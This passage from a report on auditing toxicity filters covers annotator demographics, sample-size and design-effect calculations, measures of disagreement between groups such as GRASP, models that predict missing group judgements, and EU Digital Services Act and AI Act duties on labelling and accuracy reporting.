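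Even this documentation contains a discrepancy. Aroyo and her co-authors count 49 members of Generation Z and 27 people from Generation X or older among the 104 annotators. A 2024 paper by an overlapping team has a table of the same annotators in which those two groups add up to 34 and 42. An auditor therefore needs the underlying records as well as the published summary.

Demographic records also leave out beliefs, which can affect labels more than age or gender does. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tested which information helps predict a person's toxicity ratings. The ratings came from Kumar and colleagues, who had also asked the American raters about their experiences online and whether they considered toxic comments a problem. The table shows the average error in predicting individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

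| Information given to the model, besides the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Race only | 0.88 |
| Opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem | 0.87 |
| Race, that opinion and social media use | 0.79 |
| All demographic answers | 0.79 |
| All survey answers about online life | 0.79 |
| All demographic and survey answers | 0.69 |

Questions about annotators' online lives predicted their ratings as well as demographic questions did, and annotators may find them less intrusive than questions about sexuality or religion. A developer could therefore record some relevant beliefs and experiences without collecting a full demographic profile of each annotator.

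The lowest error, 0.69, may be too optimistic. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers nearly identifies a person. The researchers divided the data by comment, so the same people probably appeared in both the training and test data, and the model could have learned their individual habits. However, adding annotators' ID numbers made the model's predictions worse, which is some evidence against this. The nearly unique sets of answers are also a privacy risk, because someone who knows an annotator could find that person's ratings in a published dataset.

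### Relabelling a sample

The broadcaster next has a second pool of annotators, with a different makeup, label some of the same comments under the same instructions. A good sample would combine comments that score close to the filter's threshold, comments in the dialect, comments that mention social groups, and some random ones. The random comments let the broadcaster estimate how often the pools differ in ordinary use, which a sample full of contested comments would exaggerate. Asking the vendor for only the comments that the original annotators disagreed about would also miss any that they all misread.

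If the vendor's labels are years old, they may differ from the new ones because people's views of a word may have changed. The auditor should also use the documentation from the previous step to recruit a fresh pool that matches the original one, and have both new pools label at the same time so that the date cannot explain differences between them. To test the instructions too, the auditor could give half of each pool the vendor's guidelines and the other half a revised version.

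Goyal and colleagues provide a model for recruiting such pools while protecting annotators' privacy. An outside company recruited the African American, LGBTQ and control pools and kept the information about each person's identity. The researchers received only pseudonymous labels, so they had to trust that the company had assigned people to the right pools.

Their selection test could also have made the pools of annotators more alike than the groups they come from. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, and the company chose the highest scorers. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the groups in the study so that they would not teach candidates a "correct" opinion, but the company was still choosing people who agreed with the researchers on other questions.

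### How many annotators an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between one pool that flags 40% of the comments and another that flags 30%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If all judgements were independent, each pool would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

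judgements. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements.

Judgements from one person are not independent, because a strict annotator tends to be strict about many comments. If each person gives m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each pool then needs about 1,024 judgements, or 52 people. The table shows how this changes with the number of judgements per person.

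| Judgements per person | Design effect | Judgements per pool | People per pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 494 | 99 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3,848 | 39 |

Having each person label 100 comments instead of 20 reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter. However many comments each person labels, a pool needs at least 36 people. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1, which the auditor should check in a pilot. If the correlation were 0.3, a pool whose members each label 20 comments would need 119 people. Smaller differences also take many more people to detect. Distinguishing 40% from 35% would take 213 people per pool, with the correlation at 0.1.

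The labelling is cheap. With five people labelling each comment, a pool of 52 can cover 208 comments. At 57 seconds per label, the median for the six students who labelled the AIMS dataset, this would take each pool about 16 hours of paid work in total. Finding the annotators costs more. Dialect speakers make up 5% of the country's population, so the broadcaster would have to screen about 1,000 randomly chosen people to find 52. Recruiting through local organisations would be faster but could produce a pool of unusually engaged speakers.

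By this calculation, the racial groups in DICES-350 are too small to reliably detect a ten-point difference, even though each person rated 350 conversations. Two groups of 23 could reliably detect a difference of about 12 or 13 points. DICES is more useful for testing an audit's methods, since a researcher can draw small panels from its roughly 100 ratings per conversation and see how much the results vary between panels.

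### Measuring disagreement between groups

Two pools may flag the same share of comments but object to different ones. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, address this by comparing agreement within a group with agreement between the group and everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and a higher value means the group has a more distinctive view. The researchers mainly measure both kinds of agreement in ways that correct for chance. To test whether an index could be due to chance, they randomly reassign the annotators' demographic profiles many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value as extreme as the real one.

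In DICES-350, neither age alone nor gender alone had a significant association with safety ratings. White men had the highest index, 1.26, and Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, which means that Asian women agreed more with annotators outside their group than with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize race and gender when recruiting annotators for this task, and that age may matter less.

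This advice is based on very few people, including only nine white men and nine Asian women. The shuffling test shows that nine random annotators from this pool would rarely agree so closely, but it doesn't show that nine other white men would agree as closely. The lack of a significant result for age is also weak evidence that age doesn't matter, particularly because the age counts conflict. In a second dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated social media posts, both age and region had significant associations.

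The index can also miss differences in strictness. Suppose a strict group is 20 percentage points more likely than a lenient group to flag each comment, and flags 50% of comments on average while the lenient group flags 30%. With many annotators, the lenient group's index would be about 1.19, but the strict group's would be exactly 1, the value for a group whose views are not distinctive. This happens because the index corrects for chance agreement, which is higher in a group that gives the same answer most of the time. White men in DICES rated conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, so some of their high index may reflect leniency. An auditor should report each group's flagging rate alongside the index.

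Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using these measures to save money. A developer could first have a broad pool of annotators label a small set of texts, find which characteristics are associated with disagreement, and then recruit for those characteristics. The first phase would need enough people in each group, or the developer might drop a characteristic that matters.

If a group is too small to recruit, a developer might ask other people to guess its judgements. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) examined such guesses for 2,338 YouTube comments on American news channels. It compared each group's most common answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement with Republicans' own answers was 0.354 for political independents' guesses about Republicans and 0.247 for Democrats' guesses. It was higher,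 at 0.394, when everyone who was not a Republican gave their own opinion. The last figure pools more people, which makes the most common answer more stable, but these results don't justify replacing Republicans with other people's guesses about them.

### Misread instructions or different values

If the two pools disagree, the broadcaster needs to know whether annotators misread the instructions, found the policy unclear or hold different values, because each calls for a different remedy.

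*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tries to distinguish these causes using only the labels. The researchers list concepts that appear in each conversation, such as a false claim or a follow-up question by the chatbot. They search for short combinations of concepts that reproduce one annotator's "unsafe" labels and compare these with the combinations that reproduce safety experts' labels.

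In DICES-350, annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Some consistently called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. The researchers interpret this as a misreading of the task. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark. The researchers attribute these objections to an unclear policy.

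The method identifies what people object to, but the researchers have to interpret why. When comparing individuals with experts, they treat objections to changing the subject as a sign of unclear policy. They treated the same kind of objection as a difference in values when Millennials, but not older annotators, objected to a chatbot that responded kindly to a flat-earth claim and then changed the subject. They acknowledge that the boundary between unclear policy and differing values is blurry, and that their models show what annotators disagree about "but not why".

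Their controlled test has the same limit. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat text about weapons as safe and another to treat text about drugs as safe, and their method correctly recovered the difference. But an annotator who sincerely considers talk of weapons harmless would produce the same labels as one following an instruction, and no method that uses only the labels could tell them apart. The study also appears to include the 19 people whose work Aroyo and colleagues judged poor, so carelessness may explain some of the apparent misreadings.

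An auditor can get better evidence by changing the instructions. The auditor could clearly remind a random half of the annotators to judge only the chatbot's response, give them an example, and then have everyone label new conversations. If the reminded half flags far fewer conversations with harmful users than the other half does, many people had misread the task. Disagreement that remains after the reminder is more likely to come from differences in values. The fitted rules would still help the auditor choose which part of the instructions to test.

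### Retraining and predicting missing judgements

A few hundred relabelled comments can show that two pools of annotators differ, but retraining most filters on each pool's labels takes thousands of texts. If the second pool labels a greeting harmless but filters trained on its labels still delete it, the cause is more likely to be the selection of texts or the learning method than the choice of annotators.

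Reweighting the existing labels is a cheaper test, as long as the developer knows which annotators speak the dialect and has enough of them. A third option is to predict what the missing annotators would have said. The system that Gordon and colleagues built for jury learning predicts individual annotators' ratings, but it is much less accurate when it has only their demographic information. Fleisig and her co-authors report that its average error on the Kumar ratings was 0.81 in that case, compared with 0.61 when it could link each annotator to that person's other ratings.

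Fleisig and colleagues instead predict the judgement of the group that a comment targets. One model predicts which group that is, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate the comment. The system reduced the average error for the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But in 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups for only 58%. Its average error was also much lower for conservatives' ratings (0.37) than for liberals' (1.24).

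A successor from 2026 needs less personal information. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, use only the annotator's group and the group that the text is about. Their model learns a separate adjustment for each and adds the two together, so it can make predictions even for combinations with few examples. The developer then chooses weights for whose view counts:

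share who would flag a comment about group t = Σ π(a, t) × share of group a who would flag it

Here π(a, t) is the weight given to annotator group a for comments about group t, and the weights for each t add up to 1. Readers of the audit can see the weights and calculate what would happen with different weights.

The experiments gave members of the targeted group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. On a hate speech dataset with Asian, Black, Latino and white annotators, the model's average F1 score was 0.65. An older design that inserts the annotator's group into the text, as Fleisig and colleagues do, scored 0.55, although it was tested without the survey answers they also use. The new model caught 70% of hateful posts for the Black group but only 53% for the Asian group. This gap between the highest and lowest groups was 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the older design and 29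 for a model that ignored the annotator's group.

These predictions are not good enough to replace the second pool, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against using their model as a substitute for recruiting minorities. They suggest using it to find comments on which a community's own judgement is most needed. In an audit, the broadcaster could choose its sample this way, running the model over millions of comments and sending dialect speakers the ones where it predicts they would disagree with the filter.

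### Comparing the filter's errors

Next, the auditor runs the filter on the relabelled comments. Outsiders can often do this without the vendor's help, because they only need to be able to send texts to the filter. The auditor should check calibration separately for each group, because the filter can look right on average but be badly wrong for one group. For example, if 30% of the country would delete comments that the filter scores at 0.3, the filter seems well calibrated. But that 30% could be an average of 10% among dialect speakers and 31% among everyone else.

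False positives depend on whose judgement counts as correct, which the broadcaster decided in the first step. Reporting the error rates under both pools' labels would show readers how much that choice matters. The auditor should also report how much abuse the filter misses.

An audit of error rates needs enough comments as well as enough annotators. If 20% of harmless dialect comments are wrongly flagged, compared with 10% of other harmless comments, the auditor needs about 196 harmless comments of each kind to detect the difference. The 208 comments in the earlier example would be too few, even if thousands of people labelled them.

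### Publishing the results

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement for Perspective, several of which apply to the final step of an audit. Developers should give each model version a permanent label, make the training data and annotation rules available to outside auditors, preserve systematic disagreement between groups, and publish what they changed in response to an audit. With version labels, an auditor who finds fewer errors a year later can at least tell whether the model has changed.

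Hartmann and his co-authors recognise that this openness conflicts with privacy. Publishing every annotator's labels together with race, age and gender would let others repeat the analysis, but could expose individuals. DICES-350, for example, has only four multiracial women among its 104 annotators. The auditor could instead publish the number of votes from each group on each comment and withhold the individual records. Other researchers could then check the comparison between groups, but they could not regroup the annotators or calculate how strongly one person's judgements correlate with each other. The auditor should therefore publish that correlation too.

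A vendor may refuse to release its guidelines or labels because they are trade secrets. It could still allow an independent auditor to run the comparisons on its premises and publish only the totals. Repeated audits also need funding, and Hartmann and colleagues have found no lasting source of money for this kind of work.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to online services generally since 17 February 2024. Article 15 requires providers, except small ones, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The Act doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct, so a company could measure its filter's accuracy against labels from the same annotators who labelled the training data.

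Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have stricter duties, which began in 2023 for the first companies. Under Article 42, they must report every six months, give accuracy figures for each official EU language, and describe their moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise. They don't have to describe the people who label training data, so a company could report excellent German moderators while using a filter trained entirely on labels from Americans. The accuracy figures also don't have to separate dialects within a language, so they could hide the broadcaster's problem.

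Article 40 may be more useful to auditors. It lets approved researchers request data from these large platforms to study risks to society, and the Act's introduction mentions training data as something they might request. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Platforms can ask the authorities to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to request data from a separate company that only sells filters.

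The AI Act addresses labelling directly, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage how their data is annotated and labelled, and to examine it for bias. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. That requirement concerns the people in the data, so a developer could meet it without recruiting representative annotators. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

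The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for monitoring and evaluating employees, so it would probably cover a toxicity classifier that an employer used to evaluate workers' behaviour. The list does not include ordinary comment moderation.

Developers of general-purpose language models have separate duties, which began on 2 August 2025 for new models and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. They must document where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for bias, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act doesn't mention who annotated the data. The AI Office could ask about annotators when it asks about bias, but neither law requires developers to publish the makeup of their annotator pools or have a different pool check the labels.
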